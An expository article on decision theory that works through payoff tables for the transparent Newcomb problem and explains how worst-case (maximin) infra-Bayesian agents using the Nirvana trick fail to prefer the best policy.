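# How worst-case (maximin) agents fail in the transparent Newcomb problem

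## What is the transparent Newcomb problem?

The transparent Newcomb problem is a thought experiment in decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose given what it wants and believes. An agent sees the contents of two boxes and may take either both boxes or one particular box. The choice is hard because a predictor filled the boxes earlier, based on a forecast of what the agent would choose. Philosophers use the problem mainly to compare theories of rational choice. In this problem, an agent that judges each plan by the worst world it considers possible can also fail to tell the best plan from a poor one.

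### The ordinary problem

The physicist William Newcomb invented the original puzzle, and the philosopher Robert Nozick first published it in 1969. Box A holds $1. Box B is opaque and holds either $100 or nothing. The agent can take box B alone ("one-boxing") or take both boxes ("two-boxing"). A predictor, usually named Omega, has already studied the agent. Omega put $100 in box B if it predicted one-boxing and left the box empty if it predicted two-boxing. Omega has left by the time the agent chooses. Nozick used $1,000 and $1,000,000, and most authors keep those amounts. The smaller amounts used here preserve the order of the outcomes and simplify the arithmetic.

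Two arguments support opposite choices, and Nozick set out both in a letter that makes up most of Gardner's *Reflections on Newcomb's problem* (1974), a column in Scientific American. The first favours one-boxing. If Omega is right 99% of the time, a one-boxer expects 0.99 × 100 = $99, while a two-boxer expects 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 101 = $2. The second favours two-boxing, because the $100 is either already in box B or not, and in both cases taking box A as well adds $1. Of the first 148 readers who wrote in to try to resolve the puzzle, 89 favoured taking only box B and 37 favoured taking both.

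Each argument follows from a decision theory. Under evidential decision theory, an agent should pick the act that would be the best news about the world. That act is one-boxing, because having one-boxed is strong evidence that box B is full. Under causal decision theory, an agent should pick the act with the best effects, which is two-boxing, because nothing the agent does now can change what is in box B.

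### Opening box B

In the transparent Newcomb problem, the agent sees inside box B before choosing. Its choice can depend on what it sees, so a complete plan, which decision theorists call a policy, must cover both the empty and the full case. We write π_ij for the policy of taking i boxes if box B is empty and j boxes if it is full. Of the four policies, π_11 always takes only box B, and π_22 always takes both boxes. π_21 takes both boxes when box B is empty and only box B when it is full. π_12 does the reverse, which looks perverse.

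Omega's old rule was to fill box B if and only if the agent will one-box. Under this rule, Omega fills the box for π_11 and leaves it empty for π_22. Omega cannot follow the rule for π_12, because that agent two-boxes if the box is full and one-boxes if it is empty, so every prediction is false. Arbital's *Transparent Newcomb's Problem*, an online reference entry, gives this as the reason no such rule can hold for every possible agent. MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, point out that the same policy falsifies even the weaker claim that Omega is right in 99% of cases. For π_21, a full box leads the agent to one-box and an empty box leads it to two-box, so either prediction would come true, and the rule does not determine which one Omega makes.

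One remedy, which C. J. G. Meacham used in 2010, is to forbid awkward policies. The more common remedy is to have Omega predict what the agent would do on seeing one particular thing. MacDermott and colleagues explain why this works. In a transparent problem, the agent sees the result of the prediction, so the prediction influences the act. If the act also determined the prediction, the dependence would be circular. But how the agent would respond to a specified sight is part of its policy, which exists before Omega touches the boxes, so the prediction can depend on the policy without circularity.

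This leaves a choice about which sight the prediction concerns, and the two options give different problems:

- In the full-box version, Omega fills box B if and only if it predicts that the agent would one-box on seeing box B full.
- In the empty-box version, Omega leaves box B empty if and only if it predicts that the agent would two-box on seeing box B empty.

Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, use the full-box rule, as does Arbital, and "transparent Newcomb" without further qualification means that version.

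The idea of looking before choosing is older than the version with two transparent boxes. In his letter to Gardner, Nozick imagined that somebody else had been staring for a week into box B through its transparent far side, but his agent still could not see in. In Gibbard and Harper's *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility* (1978), as quoted in Greene's *Success-First Decision Theories* (2018), the subject first takes what is in the opaque box and learns what it is, and only then decides whether to take the thousand dollars as well. Gauthier in 1989 and Arntzenius in 2008 discussed versions with the unconditional rule. Yudkowsky and Soares credit Gary Drescher's book *Good and Real* (2006) with the problem in its present form, which has two transparent boxes and a prediction about what the agent would do on seeing both full. Greene notes that Gauthier, Parfit and Broome use "transparency"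 differently, to mean that others can predict the agent rather than that the agent can see into the boxes.

### What each policy earns

Suppose Omega never errs. The agent's policy then settles what is in box B, and with it the payoff.

| Policy | On seeing B empty | On seeing B full | Full-box version | Empty-box version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π_11 | takes B only | takes B only | B full, earns $100 | B full, earns $100 |
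| π_12 | takes B only | takes both | B empty, earns $0 | B full, earns $101 |
| π_21 | takes both | takes B only | B full, earns $100 | B empty, earns $1 |
| π_22 | takes both | takes both | B empty, earns $1 | B empty, earns $1 |

In the full-box version, Omega's choice depends only on the policy's second index. An agent with π_12 or π_22 would take both boxes if it saw box B full, so it never sees box B full. It then gets the dollar in box A with π_22 and nothing with π_12. In the empty-box version, π_12 is the best policy, because Omega fills box B for an agent that would take only box B if it saw it empty, and the agent then takes both boxes.

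The policies π_11 and π_21 tie at $100 in the full-box version because they differ only in what the agent does on seeing an empty box, and an agent with either policy never sees one. But suppose there is a small probability ε that such an agent finds box B empty anyway, perhaps because Omega made a mistake. Then π_11 earns 100(1 − ε) on average and π_21 earns 100(1 − ε) + ε, since under π_21 the agent takes the dollar from box A. At ε = 1% the figures are $99.00 and $99.01. MacDermott and colleagues include the same small gain in their calculations, where an agent committed to one-boxing on a full box can still take the thousand if the million is missing. Since π_21 earns more than π_11 whenever ε is above zero, it has the better claim to be called the best policy.

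Under the full-box rule, Omega predicts how the agent would respond to a full box, so the prediction can be tested only when box B is full. When box B is empty, the prediction concerns a situation that did not happen. Arbital imagines people who are indignant at finding box B empty. They are probably wrong about what they would have done, since everyone who saw a full box one-boxed as Omega predicted, but they have no way to show whether they are right or wrong.

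### Choosing an act and choosing a policy

An agent that decides after looking compares only the payoffs still available to it, so it never makes the comparison in the table. If box B is full, it takes both boxes because $101 is more than $100. If box B is empty, it takes both because $1 is more than $0. Each choice gains it a dollar at that point, but the two choices together make up π_22, which earns $1, while π_21 earns $100.

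Alternatively, the agent can rank the four policies before looking, pick one, and follow it whatever it sees. Decision theorists call this updateless choice, because the agent does not revise its ranking after seeing the boxes. The agent now selects a policy instead of an act and no longer takes its observation as given, and MacDermott and colleagues argue that both changes are necessary. If the agent selected a policy but still took it as given that box B is full, every policy of taking both boxes when B is full would be worth $101, every policy of taking only B would be worth $100, and the agent would two-box as before.

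Causal and evidential agents choose individual acts rather than policies, but both would bind themselves to one-box when they see a full box if they had the chance before Omega made its prediction. MacDermott and colleagues calculate that, with the original sums and a predictor that is right 99% of the time, this raises their expected winnings from $11,000 to $990,010. An updateless agent gets the larger amount without binding itself, because it follows the policy it would have wanted to bind itself to.

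Greene explains the contrast with two experiments, both of which give correct results. In the first, the contents of the boxes stay fixed and only the act varies, so two-boxers always come out ahead by the amount in box A. In the second, the agent's whole method of deciding varies and an accurate predictor responds to each method, so agents whose method recommends one-boxing end up far richer.

### What the standard theories recommend

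When the agent sees a full box, causal decision theory recommends taking both boxes, for the same reason as in the ordinary problem. Evidential decision theory now recommends this too. It favored one-boxing when the box was opaque because that choice was evidence that the box was full. Here the agent already knows the contents, so its choice gives no further evidence about them, and taking both boxes yields $101 instead of $100. The verdicts below follow the classification in MacDermott and colleagues.

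| Theory | What it compares | Box B opaque | Box B visibly full |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | effects of each act, given what the agent sees | both | both |
| Evidential | news value of each act, given what the agent sees | B only | both |
| Updateless causal | effects of each policy, ranked before looking | B only | B only |
| Updateless evidential | news value of each policy, ranked before looking | B only | B only |
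| Functional | results of each possible output of the agent's decision function | B only | B only |

Yudkowsky and Soares's functional decision theory treats a choice as the output of a mathematical function that the agent's reasoning computes. Omega's model of the agent computes the same function, so when the agent imagines a different output for itself, it must also imagine a different prediction. For the input "box B is full", the agent considers what would follow from each output. Omega has very probably filled the box if the function returns "take B only" and left it empty if it returns "take both". With a 99% accurate Omega, one-boxing has an expected payoff of about $99 and two-boxing about $2, so the theory recommends one-boxing even though the agent can see the money. When such an agent finds box B empty, it takes the money in box A, as *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary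 Environment* (2020) notes, so its policy is π_21. The function has only one value for a given input, so one of the two outputs the agent imagines is mathematically impossible. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that they lack a satisfying account of how to reason from such a supposition.

Many philosophers find this recommendation absurd; Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory*, calls it insane. Yudkowsky and Soares reply in part by comparing the problem to Parfit's Hitchhiker. A driver finds someone dying in the desert and offers a lift only if she predicts the passenger will pay her once they reach the city, when she can no longer enforce the bargain. Arriving in the city is like seeing box B full, and paying is like leaving box A behind. People who would take both boxes often think the passenger should pay.

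Theories that share functional decision theory's picture of the agent but still take the observation as given do not all recommend the same choice. MacDermott and colleagues define an "updateful" variant of functional decision theory and find that it two-boxes on a full box. According to Arbital, timeless decision theory, a close relative, one-boxes even without any updateless feature. The results differ because the agent in the updateful variant treats box B as full whichever choice it imagines making. In timeless decision theory, the agent reasons that box B would have been empty had its algorithm returned "take both", even though it can see that the box is full.

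The evidential verdict in the table also assumes that Omega might be wrong. To evaluate two-boxing on a full box, an evidential agent needs its expected payoff conditional on the event "box B is full and I take both", which requires dividing by the probability of that event. If Omega is perfect, this probability is zero, because Omega fills box B only for agents that would leave box A behind, so the expected payoff is undefined. If the agent was also certain beforehand that it would take both boxes on seeing box B full, it gave a full box B probability zero, so the expected payoff of one-boxing is undefined too.

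In such cases, Yudkowsky and Soares use the convention that evidential theory ignores any act with probability zero. An agent that thought a full box was possible and now sees one will then one-box, but only because no other act is left to consider. They note a similar effect in the ordinary problem, where an evidential agent that is certain in advance whether it will one-box or two-box will do so whatever else it knows. Arbital avoids the difficulty by stipulating that Omega could be wrong next time, so two-boxing on a full box keeps a small probability. If Omega is perfect, that probability is zero, and a theory needs some other way to assign a value to an impossible history.

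## How does a worst-case agent reason about a perfect predictor?

A worst-case agent judges each policy by the worst world it considers possible. It can handle an impossible history simply by assigning it the highest possible value. That history is then never the worst case, so it doesn't affect the comparison between policies. One reason to want such an agent is a weakness in the ordinary Bayesian account of belief.

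### Why use a set of distributions?

A Bayesian agent starts with a list of weighted hypotheses, each a probability distribution over everything that might happen. As evidence comes in, the agent shifts weight towards the hypotheses that predicted it best. If one of the hypotheses is true, a classical theorem guarantees that the agent's predictions will approach the correct ones. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, the researcher Vanessa Kosoy pointed out that this guarantee doesn't hold if none is true, a situation learning theorists call non-realizability.

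Suppose two coins lie under a cloth, and the agent's hypotheses leave out the case where both show heads. If both do show heads and the agent uncovers one, it becomes certain that the other shows tails, so it would bet any sum on tails and lose.

Kosoy argues that an agent facing a predictor is always in this position. The agent has to compute with its hypotheses, so none of them can require more computation than it can carry out, and a predictor that simulates the agent requires more. Also, if the agent could work out what Omega had predicted, it could do the opposite and make the prediction false. The argument from computation holds even if Omega has a short description, because that description might take far too long to run. People sometimes give a cruder argument, that an agent cannot model a world that contains it because the model would be larger than the agent. That argument is doubtful,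 since a program can contain a compressed description of itself.

Kosoy and Alexander Appel designed infra-Bayesianism for this situation. They announced it in 2020, under the names Diffractor and Vanessa, in *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*. In their theory a hypothesis is a set of distributions instead of a single one, so it can describe one part of the world and leave the rest open. For example, if the world is an endless sequence of bits, the hypothesis that every even-numbered bit is zero is the set of all distributions in which those bits are certain to be zero, whatever the odd-numbered bits do. A Bayesian could average the set into one distribution, but that average would assign definite probabilities to the odd-numbered bits, about which the agent knows nothing. Uncertainty to which the agent assigns no probabilities is called Knightian uncertainty.

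The idea of representing beliefs with sets of probability distributions is much older than infra-Bayesianism. Isaac Levi (1980) and Peter Walley (1991) developed it into a general account of belief, and Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler (1989) gave axioms for an agent that judges each option by its lowest expected utility over such a set. Kosoy and Appel connected this work to learning theory and then to problems with predictors.

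Part of the older motivation for worst-case reasoning came from an experiment that Kosoy (2024) retells in *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits*. One urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and another holds 100 red and black balls in an unknown mixture. People usually value a $100 bet on red the same as a $100 bet on black from the same urn, but they value both bets less when the mixture is unknown. A Bayesian cannot value both bets on an urn below $50, because the two values must add up to $100 whatever probability the Bayesian gives to red. An agent that knows only that the probability of red is between 0.4 and 0.6, and that values each bet by its worst case, values both at $40.

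### The maximin rule

The rule behind that valuation is the maximin rule. Applied to policies, it is:

π* = argmax_π min_e E[U; π, e]

Here e ranges over the worlds in the agent's set, and E[U; π, e] is the expected utility of following policy π in world e. For each policy, the agent finds the world in which that policy does worst. It then picks the policy whose worst result is best. Infra-Bayesians attribute the minimum to Murphy, an imagined adversary who sees the policy and picks the worst world for it. Kosoy notes that the mathematics is the same as in a zero-sum game, but that there is no real opponent. Murphy represents the agent's caution about things it can't assign probabilities to.

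The theory also requires the set to contain every mixture of its members. This does not change which policy the agent chooses, because an average of expected utilities is never below the lowest of them.

The rule is attractive because it guarantees that, if the true world is in the set, the agent's expected utility is at least the worst-case value it calculated. In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) built a small working agent of this kind and gave it a choice between two slot machines. One paid out with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, and the other with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8. The probabilities could change at every step, possibly under an adversary's control. The agent always played the second machine because its minimum was higher, which guaranteed an average of at least 0.4.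 It would have kept playing that machine even if the other had paid better for a long time, since an adversary could have arranged the good run to make it switch.

Another of their experiments shows the downside of this caution. There were again two machines, but in "risky" worlds the better-paying one sometimes lost the player 1,000. Aryal and colleagues measured regret, the shortfall from what the best policy would have earned. When nearly all worlds were risky but a Bayesian agent thought nearly all were safe, its median regret was about 610, against 9.6 for the worst-case agent. When nearly all worlds were safe and the Bayesian agent knew it, its median regret was 0.4. The worst-case agent's was 39.6, because it gave up a steady income to avoid a danger that was rarely present.

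If the agent's only hypothesis were a set containing every conceivable world, the rule would be useless, because every policy does terribly somewhere. An infra-Bayesian agent therefore considers many hypotheses, each of them a set, and gives each a prior weight as a Bayesian would. To value a policy, it finds the worst case within each set and averages these worst cases by weight. (Updating on observations takes more general objects than sets of distributions, which also keep track of what the policy earns in cases that did not occur.)

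### Turning a predictor into a set of worlds

In standard models of learning, the world receives the agent's actions and returns observations. Omega does not fit these models because it responds to the agent's policy before the agent acts. Kosoy says that "Omega will predict what I do" is therefore not a legitimate hypothesis for a standard agent.

She solves this by replacing the world that depends on the agent's policy with several that do not. In each of these hard-coded environments, Omega's prediction is fixed, and the agent has Knightian uncertainty about which one it is in. The ordinary Newcomb problem, where box B is opaque, needs only two environments. The agent sees nothing before it chooses, so its only policies are π_1, which takes box B alone, and π_2, which takes both boxes. In environment e_1, Omega has predicted π_1 and filled box B. In e_2, it has predicted π_2 and left box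 B empty.

This step alone does not make the agent one-box. In e_1, one-boxing (π_1) earns $100 and two-boxing (π_2) earns $101. In e_2, they earn $0 and $1. The worst case is $0 for one-boxing and $1 for two-boxing, so maximin favours two-boxing. This is in effect the causal decision theorist's argument for taking both boxes.

The trouble is that two of these four results cannot happen. If Omega is perfect, nobody takes both boxes in e_1 or only box B in e_2. The Nirvana trick removes those results by assigning infinite utility to any history in which the agent's action contradicts the hard-coded prediction:

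| Policy | e_1 (box B full) | e_2 (box B empty) | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| π_1, takes B only | $100 | ∞ | $100 |
| π_2, takes both | ∞ | $1 | $1 |

Murphy picks the lowest number in each row, so Murphy never picks an infinite one. The worst environment is now e_1 for π_1 and e_2 for π_2. Omega predicts correctly in both cases, so the agent compares $100 with $1 and one-boxes.

Kosoy argues that an agent can believe in infinite rewards for proving Omega wrong, however badly deluded that sounds, because nothing the agent sees will ever conflict with the belief. Omega makes its prediction and acts on it, and the agent's later action shows whether the prediction was right. Because Omega is perfect, the prediction is always right, and the agent never finds out what would have followed a wrong one. The agent can therefore assume whatever it likes about that case. If it assumes Nirvana,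 the infinite reward, it will plan as though all the predictions will come true.

The trick works only if the agent cannot randomise. If it could toss a coin to decide between one box and two, the coin would have some chance of contradicting Omega's prediction, whichever it was, so the expected utility would be infinite in both environments. Tossing the coin would then look better than one-boxing. Kosoy and Appel avoid this by allowing only deterministic policies.

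The trick does not require pessimism, however. An agent that judged each policy by its best case would also one-box if the impossible cells contained minus infinity, since it would ignore those cells and compare $100 with $1. Combining minus infinity with worst-case reasoning does not work, because both policies would then be worth minus infinity and the agent would have no reason to prefer either. Infra-Bayesians reason from the worst case because they want the guarantee described above, which best-case reasoning cannot provide.

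### Contradictions as missing probability

*Formalizing Newcombian problems with fuzzy infra-Bayesianism* develops in detail a way to get the same result without Nirvana. It replaces ordinary distributions, whose probabilities add up to 1, with "contributions", whose probabilities may add up to less than 1. The missing amount is the probability of a logical contradiction. If the agent acts as Omega predicted, the world moves to its next state as usual. Otherwise, there is no next state, and the probability of that course of events vanishes.

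Outcomes here have losses instead of utilities, from 0 for the best to 1 for the worst. The agent picks the policy whose highest expected loss is lowest. The expected loss under a contribution θ is:

E_θ[L] = Σ_x θ(x) L(x)

The sum runs over the outcomes x, and θ(x) is the probability remaining on each. Vanished probability adds nothing to the sum, just like probability on an outcome with zero loss, so a contradiction counts as if it were the best possible outcome. Murphy now looks for the highest expected loss, so it again has no reason to choose a contradiction.

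To apply this to the opaque problem, let the loss be the number of dollars by which the agent falls short of $101. (Dividing by 101 would put the losses on the official scale.) A one-boxer has an expected loss of 1 in e_1 and 0 in e_2, where all the probability vanishes, so its worst case is 1. A two-boxer has an expected loss of 0 in e_1, where all the probability vanishes, and 100 in e_2, so its worst case is 100. The agent picks the action with the smaller worst-case loss, so it one-boxes.

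The formula's use of losses matters. If the agent added up utilities between 0 and 1 in the same way, missing probability would count as zero utility, the worst possible result, and Murphy would aim for contradictions. An agent that uses utilities must instead count missing probability as the full utility of 1. This amounts to a finite Nirvana reward, whose size matters once Omega can make mistakes.

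In the opaque problem, either all of the probability vanishes or none of it does. In XOR blackmail, which *Formalizing Newcombian problems* also works through, only part of it vanishes. A house has a 1% chance of termites, which would cause $1,000,000 of damage. A blackmailer who knows whether there are termites and can predict the owner perfectly sends a letter if exactly one of two statements is true: that there are no termites and the owner will pay $1,000, or that there are termites and the owner will not pay. Evidential decision theory recommends paying, because an owner who gets the letter and pays can conclude that there are no termites.

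If the owner's policy is to pay and the blackmailer has predicted this, the letter arrives in the 99% of cases without termites. The owner's expected loss is 0.99 × $1,000 for the payments plus 0.01 × $1,000,000 for the termites, or $10,990. If the hard-coded prediction is refusal, the letter arrives only when there are termites. The owner then pays, which contradicts the prediction, so the 1% probability of termites vanishes. The owner loses nothing in the other 99% of cases, so the expected loss is zero. Murphy picks the accurate prediction because it is worse for the owner, which gives the policy of paying an expected loss of $10,990.

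Now suppose the policy is to refuse. If the prediction is accurate, the expected loss is $10,000, all from termites. Under the hard-coded prediction that the owner pays, the letter arrives in 99% of cases, and refusing makes that probability vanish. The remaining 1%, with termites and no letter, again contributes $10,000 to the expected loss. Refusing therefore has a worst-case expected loss of $10,000, and the agent refuses. This is the correct policy, since the owner's choice doesn't affect the termites and paying only adds $990 to the expected loss. The worst-case agent agreed with evidential decision theory in opaque Newcomb but disagrees with it here.

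### Is the trick ad hoc?

The obvious complaint about Nirvana is that it looks rigged. We know in advance which cells of the table are impossible, so filling them with an infinite reward and then applying a rule under which infinite rewards don't count is the same as crossing them out by hand. On this view, the agent one-boxes only because whoever drew up the table removed the cell in which two-boxing pays $101, and worst-case reasoning plays no part in explaining its choice. Kosoy told AXRP that she first introduced the idea as "a kind of ad hoc thing".

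The version with missing probability partly answers this complaint, because it contains no special reward. It also explains where the infinity came from. When the agent contradicts a prediction, the set of possible next events is empty. Removing numbers from a set can never lower its minimum, and when none are left, nothing limits how high it can be, so the usual mathematical convention is that the minimum of an empty set of numbers is infinity. An agent that values each situation by the minimum over what might follow will therefore give a contradiction infinite value, even if nobody specified that value.

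Appel later found a more general derivation, which starts from two ways of describing a world. A third-person hypothesis describes the world from outside and includes the agent's acts among the events. A first-person hypothesis takes the agent's act as an input and gives the consequences. The agent needs a first-person hypothesis to compare its options. It can get one from a third-person hypothesis by supposing that it performs a certain act, ruling out every history incompatible with that act, and looking at the histories that remain.

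The agent then has to decide what value to give the part it set aside. Suppose utilities run from 0 to 1 and one distribution in the set gave the act a probability of 0.2, while a second gave it 0.8. If the part set aside counts as 0, the act is worth at most 0.2 under the first distribution. That distribution will tend to be the worst case, so the agent will judge the act mainly by the distribution that made it least likely. If the part set aside counts as 1, the act is worth at least 0.8 under the first distribution, and the worst case will tend to come from the second. This is much closer to ordinary Bayesian updating, where a hypothesis gains influence if it gave a high probability to what happened. Appel concludes that the agent should use the Nirvana trick, which gives the highest possible value to whatever the agent's act rules out.

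For the opaque problem, the third-person hypothesis needs only two histories, both with correct predictions. Either Omega predicts one-boxing and the agent one-boxes for $100, or Omega predicts two-boxing and the agent two-boxes for $1. If the agent supposes that it one-boxes, it keeps the $100 history and assigns the other the highest possible value, so the minimum is $100. If it supposes that it two-boxes, the minimum is $1. These are the same worst cases as in the table above, but we didn't have to mark any cell as impossible to get them.

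An odd side effect of this derivation is that the agent favors any act to which all of its distributions assign very low probability. For example, if its hypothesis contained only the history in which it one-boxes, supposing that it two-boxes would leave no history at all. Two-boxing would then have the highest possible value, so the agent would two-box. To avoid this, the hypothesis must include, for each option, at least one distribution in which that option is likely.

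Together, these two results refute the objection that the infinite reward is an arbitrary addition. The objection that our conclusions only restate our assumptions is harder to dismiss, because every version assumes that Omega's predictions come true. But every other decision theory that recommends one-boxing against a perfect predictor also makes this assumption.

Kosoy's case for the trick is mainly about learning. She asks what an agent would come to believe if it met the same problem repeatedly, whereas discussions of Newcomb's problem usually give the agent a complete description of the situation. Crossing out cells by hand doesn't help a learner, because it has no table to edit. It needs a hypothesis in the same form as its others, one that takes acts as input and gives observations as output. The hard-coded environments, together with Nirvana or vanishing probability, provide such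 a hypothesis, and no observation will ever count against it as long as Omega is perfect. *Formalizing Newcombian problems* concludes that if an agent playing the opaque problem repeatedly considers this hypothesis, it must converge to one-boxing to keep its regret low.

### A working agent

Aryal and colleagues also tried their agent on the opaque problem, with a predictor that could be wrong. Box A held $1 as before, but a full box B held only $10. Unlike Kosoy and Appel's agents, this one could randomise, and its policy was a probability p of one-boxing. The predictor's accuracy α ranged from 0.5, which is guessing, to 1, which is perfect. The predictor read the agent's policy and predicted one-boxing with probability:

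p(2α − 1) + (1 − α)

On average, the agent earns $10 times the probability that box B is full, plus $1 times the probability 1 − p that it takes both boxes. If the predictor's accuracy is α, always one-boxing therefore earns 10(2α − 1) − 1 dollars more on average than always two-boxing, so one-boxing is better when α is above 0.55. The threshold would be 0.505 if box B held $100. One-boxing earns $10 and two-boxing earns $1 with a perfect predictor, compared with $5 and $6 when the predictor guesses. In simulations averaged over 1,000 episodes, the agent one-boxed when the accuracy was above 0.55, two-boxed when it was below, and earned the best achievable reward in both ranges. Aryal and colleagues report that the same method also finds the best policy in two other problems with predictors, Death in Damascus and a coordination game, and that some of these problems require a randomised policy.

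This is a useful check that the program works, but it shows little about worst-case reasoning. The agent knew the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy from the start, and Aryal and colleagues say that it had nothing to learn. It also held a separate belief for each policy. To evaluate one-boxing with probability 0.9, for instance, it used the prediction probabilities for that exact policy. Because the program already linked policy to prediction, the agent did not need hard-coded environments or Nirvana. Once the payoffs, the accuracy and the policy are known, Murphy has nothing left to choose, and any agent that ranked whole policies by expected reward would have done equally well. Aryal and colleagues did not test the transparent version, where a policy also has to cover what the agent would do on seeing a box that Omega may never show it.

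## What does the agent choose when both boxes are open?

With both boxes open, the worst-case agent values the best policy, π_21, at only $1, although following it would earn $100. It also values π_22 at $1, which is what that policy earns, so the agent has no reason to prefer either one. It makes this mistake even though it ranks whole policies before looking in the boxes and the same method led it to one-box in the opaque problem.

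### Filling in the table

The agent has four policies, so the method needs four hard-coded environments. In environment e_ij, Omega has predicted policy π_ij. Under the full-box rule, box B is therefore full in e_11 and e_21 and empty in e_12 and e_22, whatever policy the agent actually follows.

To fill in a cell, we check what the agent observes in that environment, then compare the action its policy gives for that observation with the action Omega predicted for it. If the two match, the agent gets the money it takes, and if they differ, the agent goes to Nirvana.

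| Policy | e_11 (B full) | e_12 (B empty) | e_21 (B full) | e_22 (B empty) | Worst case | Actual earnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π_11 | $100 | $0 | $100 | ∞ | $0 | $100 |
| π_12 | ∞ | $0 | ∞ | ∞ | $0 | $0 |
| π_21 | $100 | ∞ | $100 | $1 | $1 | $100 |
| π_22 | ∞ | ∞ | ∞ | $1 | $1 | $1 |

In the row for π_21, the agent in e_11 sees a full box and takes only box B, as Omega predicted, so it gets $100. Omega also wrongly predicted that the agent would take only box B on seeing an empty box, but this doesn't affect the outcome because the agent doesn't see an empty box. In e_12 the agent sees an empty box and takes both boxes, although Omega predicted that it would take only box B, so it goes to Nirvana. In e_21 Omega predicted the whole policy correctly, and the agent gets $100. In e_22 the agent sees an empty box and takes both, as Omega predicted, so it gets $1.

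Omega predicts the whole policy correctly only in the four diagonal cells, which show what each policy actually earns. In eight of the other twelve, the agent acts against Omega's prediction and goes to Nirvana. In the remaining four, Omega is wrong about the policy but the payoff is finite, because the error concerns what the agent would do in a situation it never sees. Two of these errors don't change the payoff. If Omega confuses π_11 with π_21, it is wrong about what the agent would do with an empty box, but it fills the box either way and the agent still gets $100. The other two errors lower the payoff, to $0 for π_11 in e_12 and $1 for π_21 in e_22, because Omega wrongly believes that the agent would two-box on a full box.

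Nirvana does not remove those two cells because the agent never gets a chance to contradict Omega's prediction in them. If Omega wrongly predicts one-boxing on a full box, it fills the box, and the agent exposes the mistake by taking both boxes. But if Omega wrongly predicts two-boxing on a full box, it leaves box B empty, so the agent never sees a full box and cannot show that it would have one-boxed. An agent with π_21 in e_22 finds box B empty, and would be right to insist that it would have one-boxed on a full one.

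The opaque problem has no such cells, because the agent faces the same closed box whatever Omega predicted. It therefore always makes the choice that Omega made a prediction about, which reveals any wrong prediction.

Omega's rule ignores what the agent would do on seeing an empty box, so we can drop that half of the prediction and keep only two environments. In one, Omega has predicted one-boxing on a full box, and the box is full. A policy that one-boxes there gets $100, and a policy that two-boxes there goes to Nirvana. In the other, Omega has predicted two-boxing on a full box, and the box is empty. The agent never sees a full box there, so no policy can contradict the prediction. π_11 and π_12 get $0, and π_21 and π_22 get $1. Each policy's worst case is the same as with four environments.

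Changing the size of the infinite Nirvana reward makes no difference either, because the cells that cause the problem contain no Nirvana. Any Nirvana reward of at least $1 gives the same worst-case column.

### What the agent gets wrong

The agent correctly values the two poor policies, π_12 at $0 and π_22 at $1. But it values the two good policies, π_11 and π_21, at $0 and $1 as well, though each would earn $100.

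For every policy, Murphy chooses an environment in which box B is empty, which is e_12 for policies that take one box on seeing it empty and e_22 for those that take both. The agent therefore plans as if box B were certain to be empty, and so chooses to take the dollar in box A. It values a policy only by the first index, which covers the empty box, but Omega decides whether to fill the box based only on the second. The $100 therefore never appears in the worst-case column, which would be the same if box B held $1,000,000.

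The guarantee that makes the maximin rule attractive still holds. The agent calculated that it would get at least $1, and it does with either of its top-ranked policies. But this guarantee is far too low for π_21. The worst case for π_21 is $1 only because the set of environments includes e_22, which an agent with π_21 can never be in because Omega predicts perfectly.

The agent does not strictly prefer the bad policy either, since π_21 ties with it at the top of the ranking. We call the agent's behaviour a failure for two reasons. First, it ranks a policy that earns $1 level with one that earns $100, so its valuation gives it no reason to choose the better one. Second, it prefers the policy that earns $1 to π_11, which would also earn $100. This second mistake does not depend on any tie. The agent rejects π_11 because that policy would leave a dollar behind in e_12, another environment that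 an agent with π_11 could never be in.

The worst-case agent fails differently from a causal agent, which compares acts only after seeing the money. The worst-case agent ranks complete policies in advance, as other updateless agents do, but it evaluates each policy against every prediction that following the policy would not disprove, not just the prediction that the policy would produce.

### How the tie might break

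Since π_21 and π_22 are tied under the maximin rule, the agent's earnings depend on how it breaks the tie. If it picked one of them at random before Omega made its prediction, it would earn (100 + 1)/2 = $50.50 on average. This is a realistic way to build an agent, since Aryal and colleagues had their worst-case agent break ties uniformly at random in the experiment with the risky slot machines.

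More principled ways of breaking ties do worse. A common one is to prefer an option that does at least as well as its rival in every possible world and better in some. In the last two rows of the table, π_22 matches π_21 in e_12 and e_22, and it has ∞ where π_21 has $100 in e_11 and e_21. By this test the agent should choose π_22. Another common method is to compare the second-worst results when the worst are equal. The second-worst result is $100 for π_21 and ∞ for π_22, so the agent again chooses π_22 and earns $1.

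Both methods fail because they use the infinite entries. Those entries never affect a minimum, but when two minimums are equal and the agent compares the rest of each row, they favour the policy that contradicts more predictions. The agent could instead compare what the tied policies earn when Omega predicts them correctly, which would favour π_21. But an agent that can make that comparison could use it to rank all four policies from the start, without Murphy.

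In practice, an infra-Bayesian agent may not face an exact tie, because it averages its worst cases over several hypotheses. Suppose it gives 99% of its prior weight to the hypothesis in the table and 1% to a dull alternative in which somebody always fills box B, whatever Omega predicts. Under the alternative, two-boxing on a full box earns $101 and one-boxing earns $100. The agent then values the tied policies as follows:

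- π_21: 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 100 = $1.99
- π_22: 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 101 = $2.00

The agent now strictly prefers π_22, by one cent. If Omega is perfect and follows the full-box rule, choosing π_22 costs the agent $99. A different alternative hypothesis could reverse this preference, for instance one in which somebody pays a small bonus for leaving box A behind when B is full. Either way, a hypothesis with very little weight determines whether the agent gets the $100, and the correct hypothesis has no influence.

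### The same tie measured in losses

Replacing Nirvana with missing probability does not help. With the original sums of $1,000 and $1,000,000, the loss is 0 for getting $1,000,000, 0.999 for getting $1,000 and 1 for getting nothing. Contradictions again count as the best possible result, and the agent minimizes its worst-case loss.

| Policy | Highest expected loss | Environment responsible | Actual loss |
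|---|---|---|---|
| π_11 | 1 | e_12 | 0 |
| π_12 | 1 | e_12 | 1 |
| π_21 | 0.999 | e_22 | 0 |
| π_22 | 0.999 | e_22 | 0.999 |

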